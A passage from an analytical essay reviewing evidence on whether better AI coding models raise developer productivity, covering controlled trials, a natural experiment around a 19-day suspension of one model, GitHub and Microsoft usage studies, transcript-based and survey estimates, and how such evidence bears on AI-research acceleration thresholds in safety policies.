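The hour-long task from the first section, with 25 minutes for prompting the model and reviewing its code, gives a testable prediction. If a better model raises the success rate from 69% to 80%, the expected time falls from about 44 minutes to 37, a saving of 15%. But if the older model already succeeds on 95% of the tasks a developer gives it, even a perfect model would save only 3 minutes out of 28.

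Experiments that could check this are rare. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 earlier studies of people coding with AI, each of which used a single model. *CentaurEval* (2025) compares people alone, AI alone and the two together, but it used its four additional models only in conditions where people could not collaborate with them freely.

### RealHumanEval

Mozannar and colleagues gave 243 participants, 80% of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short Python tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. The others had either autocomplete or a chat window, with a randomly assigned model. The models were CodeLlama-7b, CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5, in rising order of HumanEval score. The model received the task description only if the participant typed it in.

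Without AI, a task took 400 seconds on average. Tasks took 78 seconds less with GPT-3.5, 64 seconds less with CodeLlama-34b, and 10 seconds more with CodeLlama-7b. Only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant. No group completed significantly more tasks than the group without AI, perhaps because the session was short. Participants finished 3.6 tasks on average, and saving 78 seconds on each doesn't free enough time for another.

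The gains were not proportional to the differences in benchmark scores. In the chat groups, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 22.8% faster (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were 8.3% faster (−11.2% to 24.6%). Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond some point, higher scores may bring little practical benefit.

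With about 30 people per group, the data can't establish that. If the true effect of the first gap was 2.8%, the low end of its interval, a gap 4.5 times as large would have an effect of about 12.5%, well inside the second interval. GPT-4o's users were not significantly faster than GPT-3.5's either, but the researchers added the GPT-4o group later, when the model came out, so participants were not randomly assigned to it.

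The choice of benchmark may explain part of the mismatch. Participants with AI took 11.4% longer than those without on algorithmic problems like HumanEval's, but were 26.3% faster at rearranging tables of data and 17.1% faster at editing existing code. These differences are only suggestive, but if they are real, the benchmark ranked the models on the kind of work where they helped least.

### Thirteen models and office work

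Merali ran two larger experiments, each with 13 models, and published both under the main title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. In the first, Merali (2024) found that 300 professional translators worked 12.3% faster for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train their model. In the second, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers for tasks that took about 26 minutes, none of which involved software development. One task was to correct a junior analyst's report on opening a textile factory in Greece.

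Merali estimates that each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. The calculation treats people who had no AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, so the 8% mixes the benefit of having any AI with the benefit of having a newer model.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 85 minutes with either of two models, an older one plotted at month 12 and a newer one at month 24. If the people without AI are plotted at month 0, a straight line fitted to the three points falls by 7.5 minutes a year, even though the newer model is no better than the older one.

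A cleaner comparison uses only the people who had AI. Among them, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less time, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.31). The yearly gain also appeared smaller and was not statistically significant on tasks that needed several steps in other software. Participants had a plain chat window with few tools, so that result is weak evidence about current agents.

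Experts also graded the quality of the work from 0 to 7. On the analytical and writing tasks, the models' own output improved by about half a grade for each tenfold increase in computing, and the best models averaged more than 6. People who worked with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. With the strongest models, they handed in worse work than the model produced alone, even though a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay. Merali concludes that users pulled the output back towards their own standard.

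### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The best evidence on recent coding agents comes from an unplanned interruption in access to one model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off every customer because it could not check nationalities quickly enough. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Access returned on 1 July.

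*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) treats these 19 days as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's conditions much as a researcher might. Most Fable 5 users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. The 10.8-point gap has a 95% interval of about 6.4 to 15.2 points.

Developers normally choose their own models, so an outside event that changes the model is useful. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, pull requests naming Opus 4.8 merged 2.6 percentage points more often than those naming Fable 5, so a ranking by merge rate would have put Opus 4.8, the weaker model, first. Among requests from the same developer in the same repository, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant. Most of the apparent advantage came from differences in which developers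 used each model and in which repositories.

Claude Code can add a line naming the model to a pull request. Hua used these lines on public GitHub to find 297 developers who opened at least one pull request with Fable 5 during its first three days. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 in the same weeks and had no request naming Fable 5 in the samples. The main outcome was whether a request merged within seven days. The analysis covers 6,352 requests from the Fable 5 group and 34,013 from the comparison group.

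### Difference-in-differences

Comparing only the Fable 5 users before and after June would mix the effect of losing the model with the effects of everything else that changed that month. Difference-in-differences addresses this by subtracting the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group.

Suppose the Fable 5 users merged 94% of their requests while they had the model and 91% during the suspension, a drop of 3 points. If the comparison group's rate fell from 92% to 90% over the same days, then 2 of those 3 points probably had a shared cause, such as a slow week on many projects. The remaining 1-point drop is the estimated effect of losing Fable 5.

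Hua does this for all the requests at once by fitting the equation

*Y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *γ*ₜ + *β*₀ × *Before* + *β*₁ × *First* + *β*₃ × *Restored* + *ε*ᵢₜ.

*Y* is 1 if a request that developer *i* opened on day *t* merged within a week, and 0 otherwise. The term *α* accounts for lasting differences between developers, *γ* for anything that affected every developer on that day, and *ε* for the rest. *Before*, *First* and *Restored* are 1 for Fable 5 users' requests in the two weeks before the release, the first three days after it, and the two weeks after access returned, respectively, and 0 for all other requests. The suspension is the baseline, so it has no term. The main estimate is the average of *β*₁ and *β*₃, which compares the two periods with Fable 5 to the suspension.

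The method assumes that the two groups' merge rates would have moved in parallel without the suspension. *β*₀ provides a partial check. It should be close to zero, because nobody had Fable 5 either before the release or during the suspension. The estimate was −2.6 points (95% interval: −6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but larger in magnitude than the 1.4-point effect Hua found. If Hua had used the weeks before the release as the baseline, the estimated effect would have been about 4.0 points.

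### What happened to merged work

The merge rate was 1.4 points higher with access to Fable 5 than during the suspension (−1.4 to +4.3), which is not statistically significant. Developers used Fable 5 in 82% of their requests in the first three days, 1% during the suspension and 27% after access returned. Scaling up the difference to account for this partial use, as Cui and colleagues did for developers who ignored the offer of Copilot, gives an estimated increase of 2.7 points for a request that used Fable 5 (−2.6 to +8.0).

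Alternative analyses gave estimates between −0.1 and +3.7 points. The one statistically significant result, +3.6 (+0.1 to +7.1), came from including every request, whether or not it named a model, and weighting developers equally. The main analysis weights requests equally, so developers who made more requests count for more. Hua accepts that the typical developer may have gained a few points more than the per-request average.

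The second part of the study follows developers who moved to a new model when Anthropic released it. It compares their requests in the week before each release with those in the week after.

| Upgrade in 2026 | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro, in points | Developers | Change in merge rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | 115 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | 113 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
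| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | 404 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | 458 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | 118 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |
| All five, weighted by precision | | 1,208 | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |

These developers chose when to switch, so this part is observational. Keen adopters may be better at using new tools, which should have made the new models look good, but all five estimates are negative. A fault in Claude Code lowered quality in the days after the release of Opus 4.7, which may have contributed to the first estimate. Merge rates also fell slightly among developers who didn't switch. Hua left out three upgrades, two because too few developers who switched had contributed to other people's projects and one because an earlier look at the data had already covered it. With all eight upgrades included, the result becomes −0.4 points (−1.4 to +0.6).

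Finally, Hua counted merged requests per developer per week across six upgrades. Developers who switched gained 2.4% compared with those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%). This is the closest thing in the study to a measure of productivity, but the interval is wide. If Merali's 8% a year applied to coding, it would come to about 1.4% over the roughly two months between Opus releases, which is too small to distinguish from zero in Hua's data. The interval also just includes a 10% gain per upgrade, which any employer would want.

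### How far the merge rate could rise

Developers merged almost all their requests, whichever model they used. The Fable 5 users merged about 92% of theirs during the suspension, and the developers in the upgrade analysis merged about 95% before they switched. Of the developers who switched in the six upgrades, 84% had merged every request in the week before, so their merge rate couldn't rise.

Few requests went unmerged, so a small change in the merge rate could still mean a large drop in failures. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 69.2% to 80.0% removes 35% of the failures. If Fable 5 had also prevented 35% of the unmerged requests, the merge rate would have risen by about 2.9 points on the work that used it. Hua's estimate for that work is 2.7 points. The results from the suspension are therefore as compatible with a benefit proportional to the benchmark gain as with no benefit.

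The upgrades are stronger evidence against a proportional benefit. They removed between 14% and 51% of the failures on SWE-Bench Pro. Preventing even 14% of these developers' unmerged requests would have raised the merge rate by 0.7 points, which is above the pooled interval's upper limit of +0.2. But after Hua subtracts the change among developers who didn't switch, the interval runs from −3.1 to +0.9, which includes a gain of 0.7. The comparison is also rough because a developer can close a request for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a change of plan.

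Because merge rates are high, Hua looks at outcomes with more room to change. About three-quarters of requests merged within an hour, and that share did not change with access to Fable 5 (0.0 points, −5.8 to +5.8) or after the five upgrades (0.0, −1.9 to +1.8). Among developers who had at least one unmerged request before an upgrade, those who switched did 1.3 points worse than those who didn't (−6.9 to +4.3). Automated checks, such as a project's own tests, failed on 19% of the requests where they ran, and this share barely changed after the upgrades (+0.3 points, −1.4 to +2.0).

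The failed checks are the most useful of these results, because the checks are automated and leave plenty of room for improvement. They make it harder to argue that the new models produced much cleaner pull requests and that the merge rate hid the improvement. But they cover only the pull requests that developers chose to open, after any repairs the developers had made.

### Who merges, and what a merge records

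Hua looked up who had merged a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study. In 95% of cases the request's author had merged it, and in 90% no other account had approved the change. The typical request was merged less than half an hour after it opened. These merges show that the developer, or a script the developer had set up, treated the work as finished. They provide little evidence of whether a maintainer would have accepted it, which is the standard METR used in its review of 296 patches.

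Hua acknowledges that the estimates are too small if a better model mainly helps when someone else reviews the code. To test this, Hua compared requests to projects where the developer had no public role with requests to the developer's own projects, expecting outsiders to need someone else's approval. But outsiders merged 94% of their merged requests themselves, probably because GitHub doesn't show everyone's permissions, so the comparison couldn't answer the question. Hua also looked for merged changes that developers later undid. Within 30 days, 0.3% of the Fable 5 users' merged requests were undone, the same share for both models, but developers often fix a fault without formally undoing the change that caused it.

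A larger gap in the evidence is the time developers spend before opening a request. Hua measured the time from opening a request to merging it, but not the prompting, waiting and repairing that came before. In the hour-long example, a developer whose agent fails does the task by hand and merges the result, so the merge rate is 100% whether the agent succeeds 69% or 80% of the time. Yet the better agent saves almost seven minutes per task.

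The weekly count should reflect some of that saving if developers use the time to finish more work. The size of the effect depends on how much of the week such tasks fill. If developers did nothing else, saving 15% of the time would let them finish about 18% more, which is outside Hua's interval. If the tasks took up only 15% of the day, the share that Houck and colleagues give for writing new code, developers would save about 2% of the day. That is close to the 2.4% Hua found and far too small for this study to detect.

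Counting requests also ignores their size. Anthropic quotes the payments company Stripe, an early customer, as saying that Fable 5 made a change to a 50-million-line codebase in a day that would have taken a team more than two months. A customer story in a product launch is weak evidence, but a project like that could appear in Hua's data as a single merged request, the same as a corrected spelling mistake.

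### Three days to learn a new model

Fable 5 was available for only three days before the suspension, which gave developers little time to learn what it could do. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), an experiment with image generators, suggests that this learning matters. People made better pictures with DALL-E 3 than with DALL-E 2, but running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on the new model produced only about half of the improvement. The rest came from changes in what people typed. If coding agents work the same way, results from the first few days could miss much of the eventual benefit. The upgrade analysis has the same weakness because it covers only the first week.

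The two weeks after Fable 5 returned were not a clean test either. Subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, a US public holiday fell in the same period, and Sonnet 5 was newly available. Anthropic had also added a safety filter that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8, the model developers were supposed to be switching from. Hua replies that buyers get the whole product, with its limits and interruptions, so they should care about the effect of access. That is fair for a purchasing decision, but measuring the whole product makes the study a weaker test of how much benchmark gains improve productivity.

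Most Claude Code users leave no record that Hua could use, since only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. During the suspension, 253 of the Fable 5 users opened pull requests, but only 84 opened any with a line crediting Claude. If these users gave some kinds of task to other tools while Fable 5 was unavailable, the remaining pull requests crediting Claude would no longer be comparable.

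Hua checked this in several ways. Requests that named a model were merged about as often as those with only Claude Code's standard credit line. Descriptions were about as long as before, and the share of new features stayed similar. An analysis of every request by the same developers gave +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3), but Fable 5 appeared in only 14% of those requests in the first three days and 2% after the return, so even a large benefit would barely change the average. The checks make a serious distortion less likely, but they can't show which agent, if any, wrote the unlabelled code.

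### Why higher scores left so little trace

Hua favors the explanation that developers give agents work the older model could already do. In Anthropic's survey of its own staff, for example, people mostly delegated tasks that were easy to check. Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex, so a developer who asks for small, routine changes would notice little difference. The work in Hua's data did not appear to get harder after the upgrades, judging by the length of descriptions, the number of files they mention and the share of new features.

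This explanation fits the data well, but a high merge rate is weak evidence for it. Developers also merge code they have repaired themselves, so a 95% merge rate doesn't mean the older model succeeded 95% of the time. The explanation also implies that the benefit could grow as developers learn to hand over harder tasks, which a comparison of one week with the next would miss.

The benchmark may also be a poor sample of everyday work. OpenAI found broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and the benchmark covers only work that a program can grade. METR suspects in its *Research Update* (2025) that models do best on such work. Fable 5's lead also varied by benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it was only 1.6 points, largely because one run in five fell back to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. Anyone forecasting from that score would have expected almost no change in June. Hua's study can't separate the poor-sample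 explanation from the first, because both predict that a gain on SWE-Bench Pro leaves everyday work unchanged.

The outcomes were certainly too coarse to detect a modest time saving, given how developers produce a merged request. This is true however much the other two explanations contribute. Hua's title therefore overstates the evidence. The study makes it unlikely that a typical upgrade in 2026 led developers to merge far more requests in its first week. It doesn't show that the upgrades saved them no time, or that Fable 5 was no better on the hardest work.

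A trial could settle more of this by randomly assigning the older or the newer model to each task and recording how long the developer takes. That would avoid the refusals that troubled METR's second trial, but the effect could be hard to detect. Hua estimates that detecting a change of 3 points in the merge rate after a single upgrade takes between 650 and 1,500 developers who switch. Timing each task would be more sensitive, but the difference between two good models is likely to be much smaller than the difference between using AI and not using it, which METR's first trial could measure only roughly.

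## Usage records and developers' own estimates

METR's second trial had problems because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Usage records and surveys avoid this by covering people who use AI as they please. They can also include many more people. But nobody assigns the AI at random, so researchers have to estimate what the same people would have done without it.

### A hundred thousand developers on GitHub

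*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines public GitHub activity from more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal records of Copilot use. It compares three generations of tools: autocomplete; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer supervises; and autonomous agents, which take a task and later submit a pull request.

The date when each developer adopted a tool was inferred from records of its use. For autocomplete, the evidence was the start of a Copilot subscription in 2022, when the subscription included no other AI. For Claude Code, it was the first time the developer saved a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for the agent, in a public repository. For autonomous agents, it was the signature or label that the agents put on their own pull requests.

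Demirer and colleagues then paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks, and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They required the pull request because people often start using a new tool at the beginning of a busy period. They went back a year because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

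The last step is an event study, which applies difference-in-differences to each week before and after adoption. Suppose an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 9, or 2.25 times the earlier level, while the paired developer goes from 4 to 5, or 1.25 times. The estimated gain is the difference, 100%. The table gives the average gains in weeks 21 to 30, after the initial experimenting had subsided.

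| Weekly measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The study's best-known figures, gains in commits of 40%, 140% and 180%, are rounded running totals of the commits row. Demirer and colleagues added up effects from different groups of developers and never observed one group gaining 180%. The same addition gives about 50% for "projects" and 30% for releases.

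A project here is a repository that the developer contributed to that week. A release is a packaged version of the software with a version number and a list of changes, so the final measure records that a version came out, whether or not anyone used it. Autonomous agents contribute nothing to the 30% because they can't publish releases themselves, so the like-for-like drop is from about 145% for commits to 30% for releases. The release figure also comes from far fewer people, because the calculation excludes developers with no release in the weeks before adoption. Among Claude Code adopters, that leaves 2,800 out of 17,346.

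### What the matching can't remove

To test whether busy spells explained the gains, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. Commits rose by 14% after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, and by 23% after they began using Docker, which packages software to run the same way on any machine. Docker itself may raise productivity, so 23% may overstate the bias from busy spells. A bias of that size would account for about a fifth of the gain from interactive agents and nearly two-thirds of the gain from autocomplete.

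They also point out that their autocomplete result resembles the 26% that Cui and colleagues found in company trials. But the 26% is for pull requests, where their own estimate is 11%. The trials were too imprecise to rule out either number.

Comparing across years also attributes to the tool anything that raised everyone's output more during 2025 than during 2024. The search of public repositories misses private work. Checked against GitHub's internal data, it had found only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, although it captured 73% of what those people did with it.

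The averages also give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers gained 217% and the most active quarter, who made about 21 commits a week, gained 62%. The 62% figure is more relevant to an employer of full-time programmers.

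Demirer and colleagues provide evidence on whether better models raise output, which Hua's study of upgrades couldn't settle. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. The earliest adopters of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same throughout 2022, showed no such rise. The researchers conclude that better models drove the increase more than practice did. Their data can't separate the effect of a better model from that of any improvement to the harness in the same weeks, but this is still some of the better evidence that capability gains carry over to everyday work.

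### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a "weak link" model. Each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as review, and more of one can't easily replace the other. If AI multiplies one stage's output by *G* and human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by

[*θ* × *G*ᵖ + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*p*), where *p* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

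*θ* measures how heavily a stage relies on the previous one, and *σ* measures how easily the two inputs replace each other, with 0 meaning not at all. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, so *p* = −3.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once predicts a 54% rise in files, and applying it repeatedly predicts rises of 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in repositories and 9% in releases. These predictions are close to the measured values, but a fairly close match is to be expected because the formula has two adjustable numbers that were fitted to those five results.

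In the model, an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only 9.4%, compared with 9.1% for autocomplete, so speeding up the writing of code alone would add almost nothing beyond autocomplete's gain. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which fits the model only if they also help with later stages.

The bottleneck explanation is plausible, but some of the shrinkage may come from what the study counts. AI tends to write wordier code, and Demirer and colleagues accept that this may inflate the counts of lines and files. They argue that commits didn't become smaller, because average lines per commit didn't fall, but wordier code would hide such a change. Counts of releases and repositories can miss extra work. A team that publishes a version every month makes 12 releases a year however much work goes into each, and a developer who does twice as much on one project still works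 on one repository. Testing the bottleneck explanation directly would require records of how long code waits for review.

App store data give some indication of whether new software reaches users. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level between 2024 and 2025, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may have no attention to spare for them. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer advises companies to move resources towards merging, releasing and maintaining software.

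### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

Microsoft can see which of its engineers use which tool, so its researchers didn't have to infer AI use from public traces. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers 5 January to 29 April 2026, when the company was rolling out Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two agents that run in a terminal. Engineers had been able to use Copilot in their editors for several years, so the study measures what these agents added beyond older AI tools.

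Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because engineers who had been opening at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had opened none. Use also spread through teams. An engineer's odds of trying the tool were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager were using it as when nobody was.

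Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore built a synthetic control, a forecast of what the adopters would have done without the agents. They sampled engineers who never used either tool and split them into ten groups. Using 461 days of earlier data, they fitted a statistical model relating the groups' daily merged pull requests to those of the adopters. They then applied the model to the groups' output after 5 January to predict the adopters' output.

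The adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small enough to be noise. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, which should have shown no effect. They found a change of −1.1% (−10.6% to +8.6%).

That check makes a faulty forecast less likely, but it can't rule out that some engineers started using an agent in January because they had a lot of coding ahead. All the adopters in this analysis started in the first week, and the study excluded anyone with fewer than two merged pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout, so a company that bought agents for its whole workforce could see a smaller average gain. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also acknowledge that the count doesn't show whether pull requests got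 smaller or the code got worse.

A second analysis compares each engineer's own weeks. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days. This comparison removes lasting differences between people. It also adjusts for company-wide holidays, but not for personal leave, when an engineer uses no agent and merges nothing. The researchers call the result an association, and it doesn't show that using an agent more often caused the increase.

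The two large studies rank the tools in opposite orders. At Microsoft, engineers merged 25% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. On public GitHub, commits rose by 199% among Claude Code adopters and by 43% among adopters of Copilot's interactive agent. The products and measures differ somewhat, but a reversal this large suggests that the results reflect who uses each tool and for what. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who work for GitHub's owner, Microsoft, suggest that Copilot CLI may suit the way Microsoft works.

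Microsoft's 24% is also much lower than the 65% gain in pull requests from interactive agents on public GitHub. Some of that difference is expected, because Microsoft's engineers were active programmers who already had AI in their editors, while many of the GitHub developers wrote little public code before they adopted an agent, and the least active of them gained the most.

### Time savings from transcripts

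Coding agents keep transcripts of what the user asked for and what the agent did. METR (2026) tested whether these could replace expensive trials, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, it calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI.

METR measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute blocks in which the person typed at least one message. A block counted once even if the person was running several agents. To estimate the time without AI, METR had GPT-5 read a condensed version of each transcript and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. METR instructed it to leave out failed attempts and the work of setting up agents.

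The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the true productivity gain, partly because of errors in the estimates. In a check against 34 human estimates, GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three, but usually too high. The count of time spent with AI is probably too low as well, since it would omit half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing.

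Even perfectly accurate estimates would overstate the overall gain, because people choose which tasks to give to AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who works four times as fast with Claude Code for four hours, then spends four hours in meetings. The researcher does 16 + 4 = 20 hours' worth of work in 8 hours, so the overall gain is a factor of 2.5.

People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests, one staff member judged that such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI. If the same share applied to the researcher's 16 hours and the extra tasks were worthless, the day would include about 12.5 hours of useful work, a gain of 1.6 times. The extra tasks are probably worth something, so the gain would be between 1.6 and 2.5 times, well below the original 4.

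In one of the most extreme cases, a person sent two messages asking the agent to assess 23 software tools. GPT-5 estimated that the work would take 785 minutes without AI, which gave a factor of 196. Few people would spend 13 hours on such a comparison by hand, so the agent didn't save 13 hours. Epoch AI used model judges in a similar way to study the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also calls its result an upper limit, because engineers without AI "would build less, or build differently."

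Transcripts can capture the gains from running several agents at once, which METR's trials missed. The staff member with the highest factor, 11.6, averaged 2.3 main agents at once and was active with Claude Code for more than 11 hours a day. The other six averaged 1.05 to 1.52 agents and had factors of 2.1 to 6.3. But the sample was only seven people, so the pattern could reflect one unusually intense worker.

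### What developers say they gain

Surveys can ask about the whole job, including time spent away from coding tools. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They estimated that the figures a year earlier were 28% and 20%.

The respondents had reasons to give high answers, since they were assessing their employer's product and the survey wasn't anonymous. About half had responded to posts in company chat channels, which probably attracted people with strong views. The rest were among 207 people the researchers contacted directly, 31% of whom replied. The year-on-year rise also depends on people remembering how productive they had felt 12 months earlier.

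The most useful answers are about the kind of work people did. Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work, such as data dashboards, extra experiments and fixes for minor annoyances, wouldn't have been done otherwise. A count of pull requests doesn't distinguish this work from work that somebody was waiting for. Respondents also reported that their output rose more than their time spent fell. Some spent more time on tasks with Claude, often because they had to clean up its code.

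Anthropic's later surveys were mostly smaller. According to METR, those published with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, while a chat poll for Mythos had 130. METR suspects that people answering such surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI. Their answers would then overstate the gain if they have moved towards tasks that AI makes quick.

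In its own survey, run from February to April 2026, METR tried to avoid this by asking about value as well as speed. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. Gains in speed and value can differ greatly. For example, a researcher might spend 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's tasks would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the researcher worked 3.9 times as fast. If hardly anyone needs the website, AI has barely changed the value of the week's work.

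Respondents answered three questions about value. They estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third question was about the fraction of the value. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median for speed was 3 times. On one of the value questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

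The gap between speed and value is in the direction METR expected, but the answers about value are not very consistent with each other. Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they would have produced half the value without it. The medians for those two questions differed noticeably, so the wording alone changes the result.

METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It thought one person had agents doing an impressive amount of work, but that this was probably a gain in speed or quantity rather than value.

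Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the medians may not represent technical workers in general. There is also no reliable way to correct the medians for overconfidence. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, but the survey covered other people using newer tools, so subtracting the trial's error from their estimates would be guesswork.

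### A survey as safety evidence

These problems matter more when a company uses a survey to argue that a model is safe. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited one to support its view that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected in its May review to the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its overly coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, which can matter in a small survey.

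The argument built on the survey was a larger problem. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it, and that Anthropic's argument did not account for this. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

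### When records and self-reports agree

Anthropic's staff reported a 50% productivity gain, and the company says merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67% when it adopted Claude Code. *Evolving with AI* (2026) also compares survey answers with editor logs. In the survey, 82.3% of respondents said AI had raised their productivity. In the logs, the number of characters typed rose by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users.

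This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because all three measures can count work that has little value. If a developer uses AI to build a dashboard that nobody needed, the records show another merged pull request, a transcript analysis counts hours of time saved, and the developer's survey answer reflects a sense of achievement. All three measures can therefore rise much more than the value of the work. METR's questions about value address this problem most directly, but respondents have to imagine a month without AI, which many haven't experienced for some time.

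In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but METR considers such hypothetical answers weak evidence. It suggests repeating the question and then taking away AI access for a month from some randomly chosen respondents. If METR also tracked what all respondents produced during that month, it would have a small randomized trial.

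## From more code to more research

Some safety commitments depend on the speed of AI research, which a count of merged code doesn't measure. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such threshold, from the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic reaches it when its models' capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. An expected doubling also counts. In the documents for its stock-market launch, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

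Benchmarks can't show whether more code has led to more research, and usage records mostly measure the amount of code. METR found Anthropic's staff survey weak and in May urged the company to report indicators that would give earlier warning. The remaining option is to model how coding fits in with researchers' other work.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest model comes from computer engineering, where Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster. Suppose a job takes *T* hours, a fraction *s* of which goes on coding, and AI makes coding *g* times as fast without affecting the rest. Coding then takes *sT*/*g* hours and the other work still takes (1 − *s*)*T*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

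speedup = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*g*).

If coding takes 12 hours of a 40-hour week, or 30%, making it eight times as fast cuts those 12 hours to 1.5. The same work then takes 29.5 hours, a speedup of 1.36. Even if coding took no time, the other 28 hours would remain, so the speedup can't exceed 40/28, or 1.43.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. But a researcher who can code eight times as fast has good reason to change the mix, for example by running ten experiments where only one used to be feasible. The extra experiments have some value, so the law can understate the gain.

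### Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what this implied for researcher uplift, *U*. An uplift of 2 is worth as much as having every researcher do everything twice as fast.

The first version of the model uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs into one output:

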